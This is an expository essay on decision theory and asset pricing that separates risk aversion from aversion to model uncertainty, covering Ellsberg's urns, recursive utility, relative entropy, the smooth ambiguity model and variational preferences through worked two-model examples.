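# Separating risk aversion from aversion to model uncertainty in recursive preferences and asset prices

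## Risk, model uncertainty and the valuation of future payoffs

In decision theory and financial economics, *risk* means randomness with known odds, as at a roulette table. *Model uncertainty*, or *ambiguity*, means not knowing which odds are right, where a *model* is one candidate probability law for the payoffs. An investor in a drug company faces both, because she doesn't know how a trial will turn out or which of her analysts has the right success rate for such trials. In expected utility, the standard theory of choice, a single attitude covers both risk and model uncertainty. Several newer theories allow a separate attitude toward each, and economists have built them into formulas for valuing income over time and explanations of asset prices.

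Some authors also separate ambiguity from misspecification. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, uses "ambiguity" for doubt about which model on a list is correct and "misspecification" for the worry that none of them is. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, base a decision rule on that worry. The distinction blurs when the list is long enough to leave little outside it, and *Distributionally robust portfolio maximisation and marginal utility pricing* (2021) acknowledges that it can look artificial. Ambiguity and misspecification are easy to tell apart, however, when the list has only two models.

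### Ellsberg's two urns

The case for a second attitude goes back to a thought experiment in Ellsberg (1961), *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Urn II holds 50 red and 50 black balls. A bet on a colour pays 100 dollars if a ball of that colour is drawn and nothing otherwise. Most people do not care which colour they bet on in either urn, but they would rather bet on red from Urn II than on red from Urn I, and the same is true of black.

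Let p be the probability that such a person gives to red from Urn I.

- Preferring Urn II for the bet on red means p < 1/2.
- Preferring Urn II for the bet on black means 1 − p < 1/2, so p > 1/2.

No number satisfies both inequalities. A small minority prefers Urn I both times, which leads to the same contradiction with the inequalities reversed. Risk aversion does not resolve the contradiction, because all four bets carry the same two prizes. Anyone who likes money and has probabilities in mind will therefore rank the bets only by the chance of winning, however much she dislikes risk.

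Ellsberg argued that people respond to the quality of their information as well as to what it indicates. Someone can judge red and black equally likely in both urns and still have much less confidence in that judgement for Urn I. He called this property of the information "ambiguity" and said it depends on the amount, type and reliability of the evidence and on how far the evidence agrees. When he had people imagine a sample of one red and one black ball from Urn I, they became somewhat less reluctant to bet on that urn, but the pattern of choices remained.

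Ellsberg's own evidence was informal and consisted of answers to hypothetical questions, many of them put to eminent colleagues. Some, including Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson, followed the standard axioms. Others, including Leonard Savage, who had formulated the axioms, violated them and stood by their choices after reflection. Laboratory experiments have since supported the pattern, and Formenti cites surveys of this work from 1992 and 2015. There is less agreement about whether these choices are reasonable. Epstein and Schneider (2010), in *Ambiguity and Asset Markets*, argue that it would be irrational to act as if one knew more than one does. According to Ellsberg, Howard Raiffa thought that people just needed more practice with the axioms. A theory of asset prices does not have to settle this dispute, because it only requires that investors behave this way.

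### Expected utility and the certainty equivalent

These choices contradict subjective expected utility theory, in which a person ranks uncertain payoffs X by the average E[u(X)], where her *utility function* u turns an amount of money or consumption x into a number u(x). Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices obey his axioms acts as if she held one definite set of probabilities and maximised this average. A failure to find p therefore means that the person has no single set of probabilities with which to take the average.

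If u is concave, meaning that each extra unit adds less utility than the one before, the person is averse to risk. The *certainty equivalent* of an uncertain payoff X measures this aversion. It is the sure amount that she finds equally good, so it solves u(CE) = E[u(X)]. The *risk premium* is the average payoff minus the certainty equivalent. Suppose u(x) = √x and the payoff is 4 or 16 with equal probability. The average payoff is 10. Average utility is (2 + 4)/2 = 3, which is the utility of a sure 9, so the certainty equivalent is 9 and the risk premium is 1.

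One special case makes the algebra much lighter. Take exponential utility, u(x) = −exp(−γx), where a larger γ means more aversion to risk, and let the payoff follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Then

CE = μ − γσ²/2.

The risk premium is half the variance times γ, and the mean does not affect it.

### Today's value of an uncertain tomorrow

Certainty equivalents also give a way to value consumption spread over time. Suppose a person consumes 5 today and either 4 or 16 tomorrow, depending on the coin flip. The older method adds up discounted expected utilities, here √5 + 0.9 × E[√c₁], where c₁ is tomorrow's consumption and 0.9 is the discount factor. The square root determines both how much she dislikes gambles and how much she dislikes having more consumption at one date than at another. There is no obvious reason for these two dislikes to be equally strong.

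*Recursive valuation* splits the jobs. First reduce tomorrow to its certainty equivalent, then combine that figure with today's consumption:

V₀ = W(c₀, CE(V₁)).

V₁ is tomorrow's value, which in a two-date problem is just tomorrow's consumption, and W is a *time aggregator*, a rule for trading consumption now against value later. If the person uses the square root for gambles and W = c₀ + 0.9 × CE for time, she values her prospects at 5 + 0.9 × 9 = 13.1. She is then averse to gambles but not to uneven consumption over time. With more dates, the calculation works backwards from the last one, replacing the uncertain value at each step with its certainty equivalent. *Existence and Uniqueness of Recursive Utility Models in L_p* (2020) traces this family of preferences to work by Kreps and Porteus in 1978 and by Epstein and Zin in 1989.

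Computing CE(V₁) requires a probability law for tomorrow. An agent with two candidate laws gets two certainty equivalents, and the formula doesn't specify how to combine them. She could apply a second utility function to the pair, or she could value the payoff under pessimistic probabilities, with a penalty that grows as those probabilities move away from the ones she trusts. *Robust optimal consumption, investment and reinsurance for recursive preferences* (2025) applies the second approach, adding such a penalty to Epstein–Zin preferences for insurers and investors who doubt their models of returns.

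### How far apart two models are

A penalty of that kind needs a measure of the distance between probability laws, and the usual choice is *relative entropy*. For a law p and a trusted law p*, it is

R(p‖p*) = Σ p ln(p/p*),

with the sum running over all outcomes. The logarithm records how much better p accounts for an outcome than p* does, and the sum averages this as if p were true. In other words, relative entropy is an expected log-likelihood ratio.

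Relative entropy is appealing as a penalty in good part because it is small for exactly those alternatives that are hard to rule out with data. Suppose the trusted model is a fair coin and the alternative is a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. Each head adds ln(0.75/0.5) = 0.405 to the evidence for the alternative, and each tail adds ln(0.25/0.5) = −0.693. If the alternative is true, the average per toss is 0.75 × 0.405 − 0.25 × 0.693 = 0.131, which is its relative entropy. Evidence from independent tosses adds up, so a hundred tosses give 13 on average, which is overwhelming. If the alternative instead lands heads 51% of the time, its relative entropy is 0.0002 per toss, and a hundred tosses give only 0.02 on average, far too little to rule it out.

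Relative entropy is zero only when the two laws coincide. Swapping the laws can change its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If the trusted law is a coin that lands heads with probability 3/4 and the alternative is a fair coin, relative entropy is 0.144, but with the roles reversed it is 0.131. If the trusted law says that a coin always lands heads, the relative entropy of a fair coin is infinite, because the fair coin can land tails and the trusted law rules that out.

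### Discount factors and risk-neutral probabilities

So far the values belong to one person. Market prices need two more ideas. Suppose that the economy will be in a boom or a slump next year, each with probability one half, and that a share will pay 20 in the boom and 10 in the slump. Investors care more about a dollar in the slump, when they have fewer of them. A *stochastic discount factor* M expresses this as a weight that differs between the two states, and the price of any payoff X is

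price = E[M X].

Let M be 0.76 in the boom and 1.14 in the slump. The share then costs ½(0.76 × 20 + 1.14 × 10) = 13.3. A sure dollar next year costs the average of M, which is 0.95. At that rate, the share's average payoff of 15 would be worth 14.25 if nobody minded risk. The share's price is 0.95 lower than that because it pays least when money is scarcest. Cochrane's (2000) textbook draft introduces M in its first chapter alongside the marginal rate of substitution, the rate at which an investor would trade consumption today for consumption in a given state tomorrow. Hansen (2014) argues in his Nobel lecture that the randomness of M lets a model of the economy predict *risk prices*, the compensation investors receive for exposure to economic shocks.

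The same price can be calculated with *risk-neutral probabilities*, which are each state's probability multiplied by its M and divided by 0.95. The boom gets 0.5 × 0.76/0.95 = 0.4 and the slump gets 0.6. The share's price is then the discounted average of its payoffs, 0.95 × (0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10) = 13.3, as if investors didn't mind risk but thought the boom less likely than they really do. This resembles the urn example, since Ellsberg observed that many people facing ambiguity act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than they really believe.

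Such probabilities exist exactly when the market offers no *arbitrage*, that is, no trade that costs nothing, can never lose and sometimes gains. If the share cost 9, one could borrow 9 to buy it, owe 9/0.95 = 9.47 next year and collect at least 10. No probabilities can produce a price of 9, because the discounted average of 20 and 10 is never below 9.5. The converse, that suitable probabilities exist whenever arbitrage is absent, is harder to prove. Rubinstein (2005), in *Great Moments in Financial Economics*, states this result, the fundamental theorem of asset pricing, in terms of state prices, the cost today of one dollar in one particular state, and compares its standing in finance to that of Newton's laws of motion. Schachermayer (1992), in *A Hilbert space proof of the fundamental theorem of asset pricing*, shows by elementary means that the absence of arbitrage is enough when trading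 happens at finitely many dates. Trading in continuous time needs a stronger condition, and Delbaen and Schachermayer (1998) remark on how hard it is to state the theorem sharply in full generality.

The theorem does not explain why the risk-neutral probabilities take the values they do. A risk-neutral probability of 0.4 for a boom is consistent with investors who believe the odds are even and dislike slumps, but also with investors who believe the probability is 0.4 and are indifferent to risk.

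### One payoff, two models

The following example adds model uncertainty to the pricing of an asset that makes a single payment one period from now. The interest rate is zero. The payment is normally distributed with variance 9 under both models, and its mean is 10 under the good model and 6 under the bad model. The agent's *reference belief*, her undistorted probability that a given model is right, is one half for each model.

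Averaged over the models, the payoff has mean 8 and variance 13. Of that variance, 9 is risk, which would remain if she knew the right model, and 4 comes from not knowing it. The relative entropy of either model with respect to the other is (10 − 6)²/(2 × 9) = 0.89, so she could usually tell which is true from a handful of independent payments, but often not from one.

If the agent has exponential utility with γ = 0.2, the risk premium within each model is 0.2 × 9/2 = 0.9, so the payoff is worth 9.1 to her if the good model is right and 5.1 if the bad one is. The difference, 4, is the *model gap* Δ. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser averages utility over both sources of randomness, which gives a certainty equivalent of 6.71. This is 1.29 below the mean of 8. Risk within each model accounts for 0.90 of the discount, and not knowing which model is right accounts for the other 0.39. She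 applies this second discount without any special aversion to model uncertainty, because her ordinary risk aversion also applies to the gamble between 9.1 and 5.1. An agent with Ellsberg's preferences would value the payoff at less than 6.71.

How much lower would the figure be, and what would an outsider learn from it? This raises two further questions. The first is whether the two attitudes can be set separately, so that her distrust of the models rises while γ stays at 0.2. The second is whether a discount observed in a market can be split into a charge for model uncertainty and a charge for all other risk.

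There is reason for caution about both the attitudes and the prices. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?* describes a recursive formula that economists first read as extreme risk aversion, but that fits an agent who doubts her model of consumption growth equally well. Wren (2025), in *Status Quo Bias and Asset-Pricing under Model-Risk*, studies an asset with two models, as here, and assumes that the premium for ordinary risk is the same under both. The asset's price must then lie between its price if everyone knew the good model was right and its price if everyone knew the bad one was. It is therefore a weighted average of the two, and if there is no arbitrage, the weights act as risk-neutral probabilities of the models. The agent's valuation of 6.71 illustrates this, although it is not a market price. It puts a weight of about 0.40 on the good model, to which she assigns a probability of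 0.50. A pessimist who believed the probability was 0.40, and simply averaged 9.1 and 5.1 at those odds, would arrive at almost the same figure.

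## Two attitudes and two utility functions

Decision theorists separate aversion to risk from aversion to model uncertainty by comparing people who differ in one attitude and agree in everything else.

### Comparing two agents

Suppose Ann and Bob assign the same probability to every event. Bob is *more risk averse* than Ann if, whenever she prefers a sure amount to an uncertain payoff, he does too. His certainty equivalent for any payoff is then no higher than hers. If both have exponential utility, Bob is more risk averse than Ann exactly when his γ is at least as large as hers.

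Epstein (1999), in *A Definition of Uncertainty Aversion*, observes that this test no longer isolates risk aversion when some probabilities are unknown. A sure amount involves neither risk nor ambiguity, so Bob could favor it more than Ann does because he is more averse to risk or because he is more averse to ambiguity. Epstein therefore replaces the sure amount with any *unambiguous* payoff, one that depends only on events with agreed probabilities, such as a draw from Ellsberg's Urn II. Bob is *more ambiguity averse* than Ann if he prefers an unambiguous payoff to another payoff whenever she does.

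This test also requires Ann and Bob to have the same attitude to risk. The other payoff may itself be unambiguous, in which case Bob must agree with Ann about which of the two is better, and this holds for every pair of unambiguous payoffs. The definition therefore cannot rank people who differ in both attitudes, which is why Epstein calls the separation partial.

Ghirardato and Marinacci (1997), in *Ambiguity Made Precise*, reach the same restriction differently. They return to sure amounts, the only payoffs they think everyone must regard as unambiguous, and separately require that the two people share a utility function. The requirement matters when, for example, two people face an urn with red and black balls in unknown proportion and both treat the colours as equally likely, but one has utility u(x) = x and the other u(x) = √x. The first would accept 50 dollars in place of a bet that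 pays 100 dollars on red, and the second would accept 25. Both ignore the ambiguity, yet a comparison based on sure amounts alone would make the second person look more averse to it.

To check whether two people share a utility function, Ghirardato and Marinacci look at trade-offs within bets on a single event, such as how much larger the prize must be to make up for a smaller consolation payment. Ambiguity about the event affects all these bets in the same way, so it does not distort the trade-offs. Comparing people with different utility functions requires measuring both functions in full and restating every payoff in units of utility.

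### Two benchmarks for neutrality

Ranking people by how averse they are does not settle who counts as neutral. For risk, the usual neutral benchmark is a person who cares only about the average payoff. For ambiguity, Ghirardato and Marinacci use subjective expected utility as the benchmark, so a person is ambiguity averse if she is more ambiguity averse than some expected-utility maximiser. Epstein's broader benchmark includes everyone who is *probabilistically sophisticated*, which means that she assigns a definite probability to each event and judges a payoff only by the probabilities of its outcomes, however she then uses those probabilities.

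A third person at the same urn has utility u(x) = x and would pay 25 dollars for the bet on red and 25 for the bet on black. Ghirardato and Marinacci count her as ambiguity averse, because an expected-utility maximiser who had her utility function and thought the colours equally likely would pay 50. Epstein's benchmark allows a different account, in which she thinks each colour has a probability of one half but treats every even chance as if it were a one-in-four chance. If she would also pay only 25 dollars for a bet that pays 100 dollars on heads when a fair coin is tossed, then ambiguity does not explain her caution.

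Epstein assumes that the analyst has plenty of such coins. Ghirardato and Marinacci prefer not to assume this, since people may disagree about which events are unambiguous. They accept that their definition will sometimes classify an unusual treatment of known odds as ambiguity aversion, and even suggest "chance aversion" as an alternative name. But without the coins, Epstein's wider benchmark can miss ambiguity aversion. For example, two urns might each hold 100 balls, one with at least 40 of each colour and the other with at least 10. A cautious person with linear utility pays 40 dollars for a bet on either colour from the first urn and 10 dollars for one from the second. If sure amounts are the only unambiguous payoffs, she counts as ambiguity neutral under Epstein's benchmark, which is hard to believe.

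The disagreement matters little for the two-model example. The benchmarks differ only for people who depart from expected utility even when they know the odds, and the model economists most often use to separate the two attitudes assumes there are no such people.

### The smooth ambiguity model

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, give the agent a *primary* utility function u, which applies within each model, and a *secondary* utility function v, which applies across models. The agent values an uncertain payoff X in two steps.

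1. For each model m, she finds the certainty equivalent that she would assign if she knew m to be right: CEₘ = u⁻¹(Eₘ[u(X)]).
2. She treats these certainty equivalents as the prizes of a gamble whose odds are her reference beliefs πₘ, and finds the certainty equivalent of that gamble using v: V = v⁻¹(Σ πₘ v(CEₘ)).

If v and u are the same function, the inverse in step 1 cancels the v in step 2, leaving u⁻¹(Σ πₘ Eₘ[u(X)]). This is ordinary expected utility with the models averaged into a single probability distribution, so the agent is ambiguity neutral. She is ambiguity averse when v is more concave than u, so that she dislikes a gamble over models more than a gamble at the same odds on a roulette wheel. Equivalently, she is ambiguity averse when the function φ = v∘u⁻¹, which is applied to the expected utility under each model, is concave. If two agents have the same u and the same beliefs,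 the one whose φ is a concave transformation of the other's is more ambiguity averse.

Ellsberg's choices now follow. Suppose the agent thinks that Urn I holds either 25 or 75 red balls, with equal probability. Let winning have utility 1 and losing utility 0, and let φ(y) = √y. A bet on red from Urn I has expected utility 0.25 or 0.75, so its score is (√0.25 + √0.75)/2 = 0.683. A bet on red from Urn II has expected utility 0.5 under either composition of Urn I, so its score is √0.5 = 0.707. The scores for black are the same, so she prefers Urn II whether she is betting on red or black. She finds a bet on Urn I as good as a known 46.7% chance of winning, since 0.683² = 0.467.

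An agent is neutral toward model uncertainty when v = u. If v is linear and u is concave, she is ambiguity loving. She is averse to gambles on a roulette wheel but indifferent to gambles on which model is right, so she prefers the second kind whenever the odds are equal and would choose Ellsberg's Urn I.

An early draft by Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), under the same title, derives the formula from three assumptions. The agent maximises expected utility over lotteries with known odds, and her choices among them reveal u. She also maximises expected utility over bets on which model is right, known as *second-order acts*, and these choices reveal v and π. Finally, she ranks any ordinary payoff as if it were a bet that pays CEₘ when model m is right. A further assumption keeps u and v fixed when her information changes, so that u and v describe her tastes and π describes what she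 knows.

That last division is the smooth model's main selling point. An older theory, the maxmin model of Gilboa and Schmeidler, gives the agent a set of probability laws and has her value each payoff under the worst of them. Klibanoff and colleagues object that a larger set could mean either that she knows less or that she is more cautious, and that the theory gives no way to tell which. Epstein and Schneider argue that the maxmin model still separates ambiguity attitude from risk attitude, because enlarging the set makes the agent more ambiguity averse without changing u. Both claims are correct, since the maxmin model achieves that separation but does not separate ambiguity attitude from beliefs, as the smooth model is also meant to do. The smooth model approaches maxmin behaviour as φ becomes more and more concave.

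### Splitting the discount

In the two-model example, the payoff has variance 9 and a mean of 10 or 6 with equal probability. Both utilities are exponential, with u(x) = −exp(−γx) and v(x) = −exp(−ηx). The agent is ambiguity neutral when η = γ and ambiguity averse when η > γ.

Set γ = 0.1. Risk takes 0.1 × 9/2 = 0.45 off the value under each model, so the payoff is worth 9.55 if the good model is right and 5.55 if the bad one is. These two values have an average of 7.55 and lie Δ = 4 apart, so step 2 gives

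V = 7.55 − (1/η) ln cosh(ηΔ/2),

where cosh z is the average of eᶻ and e⁻ᶻ. With η = 0.1 the agent is neutral and V = 7.35. With η = 0.5 she is ambiguity averse and V = 6.68.

The discount from the mean of 8 has two parts. The *non-model premium* is the 0.45 that she requires for risk within the models. The *model-risk premium* is the rest, which she requires for not knowing which model is right. The *ambiguity premium* is the portion of the model-risk premium beyond what an ambiguity-neutral agent with the same γ would require.

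| η (with γ = 0.1) | Value | Non-model premium | Model-risk premium | Ambiguity premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear v) | 7.55 | 0.45 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 0.1 (neutral) | 7.35 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 6.68 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| no upper limit (maxmin) | 5.55 | 0.45 | 2.00 | 1.80 |

The negative entry in the first row belongs to the ambiguity-loving agent, whose v is linear. She requires no premium for model risk, whereas an ambiguity-neutral agent would require 0.20.

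For small coefficients there is a handy approximation, in which γ acts on the variance within the models and η on the variance between them:

V ≈ 8 − γ × 9/2 − η × 4/2.

With η = 0.1, the approximation gives a model-risk premium of 0.20, which is correct to two decimals. With η = 0.5, it gives 1.00, while the exact premium is 0.87. The approximation overshoots because the certainty equivalent of a gamble between 9.55 and 5.55 cannot fall below 5.55, however large η becomes.

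The ambiguity premium depends on both coefficients. If γ rises to 0.2 while η stays at 0.5, the non-model premium doubles to 0.90, and the model-risk premium stays at 0.87 because the gap between the models is still 4. But the premium an ambiguity-neutral agent would require for model risk rises from 0.20 to 0.39, so the ambiguity premium falls from 0.67 to 0.48. Because the agent is more risk averse, less of her caution about the models counts as ambiguity aversion. Two agents with the same η but different γ treat the gamble over models identically but differ in how far they are from ambiguity neutrality, so a comparison of ambiguity attitudes has to hold risk attitudes fixed.

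Exponential functions simplify the premia but are somewhat unrealistic. Adding a sure 10 to the payoff raises its value by exactly 10 and leaves every premium unchanged. Klibanoff and colleagues measure ambiguity aversion in units of utility, by −φ″/φ′. For exponential u and v, φ(y) = −(−y)^(η/γ), where y is negative, and the measure is (η/γ − 1)/|y|, which rises as the agent becomes better off and y approaches zero. Fabbri, Principi and Stanca (2024), in *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes*, build their theory around experimental evidence that ambiguity becomes easier to bear as welfare improves, so by this measure ambiguity aversion moves in the wrong direction under the exponential pair.

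### Epstein's urns and the reply

The split between tastes and beliefs depends on the assumption about bets on models. Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, argues against that assumption with a thought experiment. It starts from another of Ellsberg's urns, which holds one red ball and two others that are blue or green in an unknown mix. People typically prefer the bets with known odds, choosing red over blue but "blue or green" over "red or green".

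Epstein adds a second urn of three labelled balls. One ball is labelled r, and the other two are labelled b or g in an unknown mix. A draw from this label urn determines how the colour urn is filled.

- If the label is r, the colour urn gets one ball of each colour.
- If the label is b, it gets one red ball and two blue ones.
- If the label is g, it gets one red ball and two green ones.

A person who avoids ambiguous bets on colours should avoid ambiguous bets on labels for the same reason. But each label fixes the probabilities of the colours, so Epstein takes the labels to be the models. The theory then requires expected utility for bets on labels, which rules out Ellsberg's pattern. If anything, he argues, the person should be more cautious about the labels. The chance of a blue ball is at least 1/9, because label r has a probability of 1/3 and blue has a probability of 1/3 given that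 label, whereas there may be no ball labelled b at all.

His next example concerns a single person in two situations. The label urn now holds 90 balls, of which 30 are labelled r. In the second situation, she also learns that there are at least 20 balls with each of the other labels. This makes a bet on blue less ambiguous, so she should pay more for it. But by symmetry, her beliefs about the labels are one third each in both situations. If u and π stay the same, only a change in φ can explain the higher price, and φ was supposed to be a fixed taste. Epstein accepts that the model can compare two people who face the same situation with the same beliefs. But he rejects measuring φ in an Ellsberg experiment and then using it in a model of asset prices: "We see no justification for such an exercise."

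Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012) reply in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* that Epstein chose the wrong models. The person is unsure what the label urn contains, so the candidate models are its possible contents, each of which gives a definite probability to each combination of label and colour. In their version, the label urn holds six balls, two of them labelled r, which leaves five possibilities for the other four.

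| Other four balls | 4 b | 3 b, 1 g | 2 b, 2 g | 1 b, 3 g | 4 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of drawing label b | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Chance of drawing a blue ball | 5/9 | 4/9 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 1/9 |

Label r and a red ball each have a chance of 1/3 in every column. An agent with a concave φ and symmetric beliefs therefore prefers r to b and red to blue, and her preference is stronger for the labels, where the chances vary more across columns. This is what Epstein said a sensible person would do. If φ is the square root and the five columns are equally likely, she finds a bet on label b as good as a known 25.2% chance of winning, a bet on a blue ball as good as 31.2%, and a bet on red or on r as good as 33.3%. If she then learns that at least one ball is labelled b and at least one g, the outer columns drop out, and the bet on blue rises to 32.7% solely because her beliefs have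 changed.

Epstein had foreseen a defence of this kind. He argued that if the label urn exists only in the agent's imagination, a theorist can always change the list of models, so no choice could ever refute the assumption about bets on them. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that the assumption is testable when both urns are physically present, and that the theory's implications for ordinary bets are testable in any case. They also deny that the theorist can pick whatever list suits the data. The description of the world must be detailed enough to express all the agent's information, and once it is fixed, the possible models are the probability laws on it.

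The reply removes the paradox, but it also shows how much the valuation depends on what counts as a model. In the running example with γ = 0.1 and η = 0.5, suppose that chance decides whether the payoff follows the good or the bad law, and that the chance of the good law is either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability. If the two laws are the models, as in Epstein's treatment of the labels, the payoff is worth 6.68. If the two chances are the models, as in the reply, the agent uses u to average over the laws and v only for her doubt about the chance, and the payoff is worth 7.23. Her tastes and overall odds are the same in both calculations. An experimenter can choose the models based on what she told her subjects, but an economist studying a market usually has to guess, and the guess affects how he can use an η estimated in the laboratory.

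Epstein's second thought experiment concerns the value of randomising. In Epstein and Schneider's simple version, a person who considers a sure amount c exactly as good as an ambiguous bet is offered a coin flip between the two. In the maxmin model the flip is also worth c. Epstein and Schneider find this reasonable, since mixing the bet with a sure amount makes its odds no clearer. In the smooth model the flip is worth more than c, because the coin halves the gap between the two models. The agent who found the bet on Urn I as good as a known 46.7% chance of winning finds the flip as good as a 47.5% chance. Klibanoff and colleagues consider this behaviour intuitive. Because the two theories predict different values for the flip, an experimenter can test them with an ordinary choice that involves no bets on models.

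### Can anyone bet on a model?

Bets on models are also a problem in practice because hardly anyone makes them. An investor bets on a share price, never directly on the probability law behind it. Without such bets, it may be impossible to identify the investor's beliefs about models. For example, if φ is linear, any two sets of beliefs with the same average law lead to the same choices among ordinary payoffs.

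Kyoungwon Seo showed in 2009 how to do without them. His agent chooses among lotteries whose prizes can themselves be ambiguous bets, so chance enters both before and after the uncertain event. Her attitude to the first stage then reveals v. This approach yields the same formula but has an awkward implication. Suppose a coin flip decides whether she gets a 25% or a 75% chance of a prize. Her overall chance is 50%, but she can be ambiguity averse only if she values this two-stage lottery differently from a plain 50% chance. *Intertemporal substitution and recursive smooth ambiguity preferences* (Hayashi and Miao, 2011) extends both Seo's approach and the original to choices over time.

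To Epstein, this ties a reasonable attitude to what is arguably a mistake in handling known probabilities. He thought the original smooth model had a similar problem. If an agent learns the exact contents of the label urn and her beliefs about the labels do not change, she faces a two-stage lottery with known odds but still treats it as ambiguous. Klibanoff and colleagues reply that on the fuller list of models she now knows which one is right, so she maximises expected utility. Their theory does not have the implication, but only because it keeps the bets on models that Seo wanted to avoid. It is unclear whether real people link the two attitudes, because the experiments cited in *Cautious and Globally Ambiguity Averse* (Evren, 2017) give conflicting results on how closely they go together.

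Bets on models can also take less exotic forms. Klibanoff and colleagues noted in their draft that an agent can bet on a model by betting on any verifiable event that would lead the agent to adopt that model on learning of it. For example, a manager who consults several experts could bet on which of them is best informed. Hayashi and Miao suggest a bet on whether the economy is in a boom or a recession, where each regime has its own law for consumption growth. They add that standard theory already relies on objects that nobody trades, such as assets that pay out in lottery tickets.

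Denti and Pomatto (2022) give the most direct answer in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, where they derive the smooth model from preferences over ordinary acts alone. In particular, they study an agent who believes that data could reveal the true law. For her, a bet on a model is a bet on what a long enough record would show. If the asset in the example made many independent payments, betting on the good model would amount to betting that their average ends up above 8. With only one payment, nobody could settle such a bet with certainty, because any payment possible under one model is also possible under the other.

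## The variational term: a penalty on departures from a trusted model

The smooth model represents distrust of the models by the curvature of a second utility function. Another family of theories keeps a single utility function and lets the agent doubt her probabilities instead. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, study agents who value an uncertain payoff X at

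V(X) = min over p of { Eₚ[u(X)] + c(p) }.

The agent values a prospect by adding a penalty c(p) to its expected utility under each probability law p and taking the lowest total. The penalty is low for laws she finds credible and high for far-fetched ones, which therefore rarely affect the value. It is never negative, and it is zero for at least one law, so a sure amount is worth exactly its utility. Such preferences are called *variational*. The utility function u represents attitudes to risk, and c represents attitudes to ambiguity.

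Two older theories are the extreme cases. If c is zero for one law and infinite for all others, only that law can achieve the minimum, so V is expected utility. If c is zero for every law in some set and infinite outside it, V is the worst expected utility in the set, which is the maxmin model. Between these extremes, c rises gradually as p becomes less credible. Righi (2024), in *Optimal hedging with variational preferences under convex risk measures*, recommends a gradual penalty to traders who hedge options, because a pure worst-case rule can be so severe that it leaves them with a trivial strategy.

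Ellsberg's Urn I, which holds an unknown mix of red and black balls, illustrates the formula. Suppose winning has utility 1, losing has utility 0, and the penalty c(p) is the relative entropy of p with respect to a fair draw. For a bet on red, the sum of expected utility and the penalty is lowest when the probability of red is 0.27. Expected utility is then 0.27 and the penalty is 0.11, so the bet is worth 0.38. A bet on black is also worth 0.38, but the sum is lowest when the probability of red is 0.73. The agent therefore finds either bet as good as a known 38% chance of winning, and prefers Urn II, where the chance is known to be 50%, for both colours. No single probability of red could produce these choices, but the formula can because the probability that minimizes the sum depends on the bet.

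### Weak certainty independence

Maccheroni and colleagues use a framework, due to Anscombe and Aumann, in which the prize in each state of the world can itself be a lottery with known odds, so payoffs can be mixed. A 50:50 mixture of X and Y is a coin flip that decides which of the two the agent receives. *The Structure of Variational Preferences* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2014) lists five axioms, two of which distinguish the theory. The other three are standard: the agent can rank all payoffs consistently, she prefers a payoff that is better in every state, and her ranking has no sudden jumps.

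*Uncertainty aversion* requires that if X and Y are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. A coin flip between betting on red and betting on black from Urn I wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains. The agent above values this flip at 0.50, although she values each bet at only 0.38. Expected utility rules out this preference for the flip through its independence axiom, which requires the ranking of two payoffs to stay the same when both are mixed with any third payoff. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025) explain in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* that the third payoff may remove the ambiguity from one mixture but not from the other.

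*Weak certainty independence* keeps the part of independence that avoids this problem. If the agent prefers a mixture of X with a sure prize x to a mixture of Y with x in the same proportions, she must still do so when a different sure prize y replaces x in both. The replacement changes utility by the same amount in every state, so it does not affect how ambiguous either mixture is. Xia (2020), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, expresses the axiom as translation invariance, meaning that adding k units of utility in every state adds exactly k to V. The variational formula has this property because the added k raises expected utility by k under every model and does not change the penalty.

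The maxmin model needs a stronger axiom, *certainty independence*, under which changing the mixing proportions also leaves the ranking of bets unchanged. Mixing a bet with more of a sure prize lowers the stakes, so a maxmin agent's caution cannot depend on the stakes. A variational agent can become more cautious as the stakes rise, because the penalty on a pessimistic probability law is fixed while the amount by which that law lowers a bet's expected utility grows with the prize.

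| Utility of the prize in Urn I | Equivalent known chance, entropy cost | Equivalent known chance, maxmin over 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.8% | 40% |
| 1 | 38.0% | 40% |
| 10 | 6.9% | 40% |

This also determines how the agent values Epstein and Schneider's coin flip between an ambiguous bet and a sure amount that she finds equally good. With the entropy cost, she values the bet and the sure amount at 0.38 each and the flip at 0.41, so she prefers the flip to either, as she does in the smooth model.

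Both axioms conflict with some experimental evidence. Weak certainty independence implies that aversion to ambiguity stays the same when the agent becomes better off in every state. Fabbri and colleagues cite experiments by Baillon and Placido in which roughly 40% of subjects behaved this way, while another 40% became less averse. Xia cites experiments in which people violated uncertainty aversion by seeking out ambiguous bets on subjects they felt they knew well. If one drops that axiom and keeps the rest, the agent acts as if an optimistic self first picked the most favourable cost function from a set and a pessimistic self then picked the worst law.

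### Changing one attitude at a time

Choices among lotteries with known odds reveal u. Every law p gives such a lottery the same expected utility, so the minimum cost of zero applies and c drops out. Once u is known, the values of ambiguous payoffs reveal c. The formula implies that V(X) is at most Eₚ[u(X)] + c(p) for every payoff and every law, so

c(p) ≥ V(X) − Eₚ[u(X)].

The penalty on a probability distribution is the largest difference, across all payoffs, between a payoff's value and its expected utility under that distribution. In the urn example, the bet on red has a value of 0.38, but its expected utility is 0.27 if red has a probability of 0.27. The difference, 0.11, is the penalty on that distribution.

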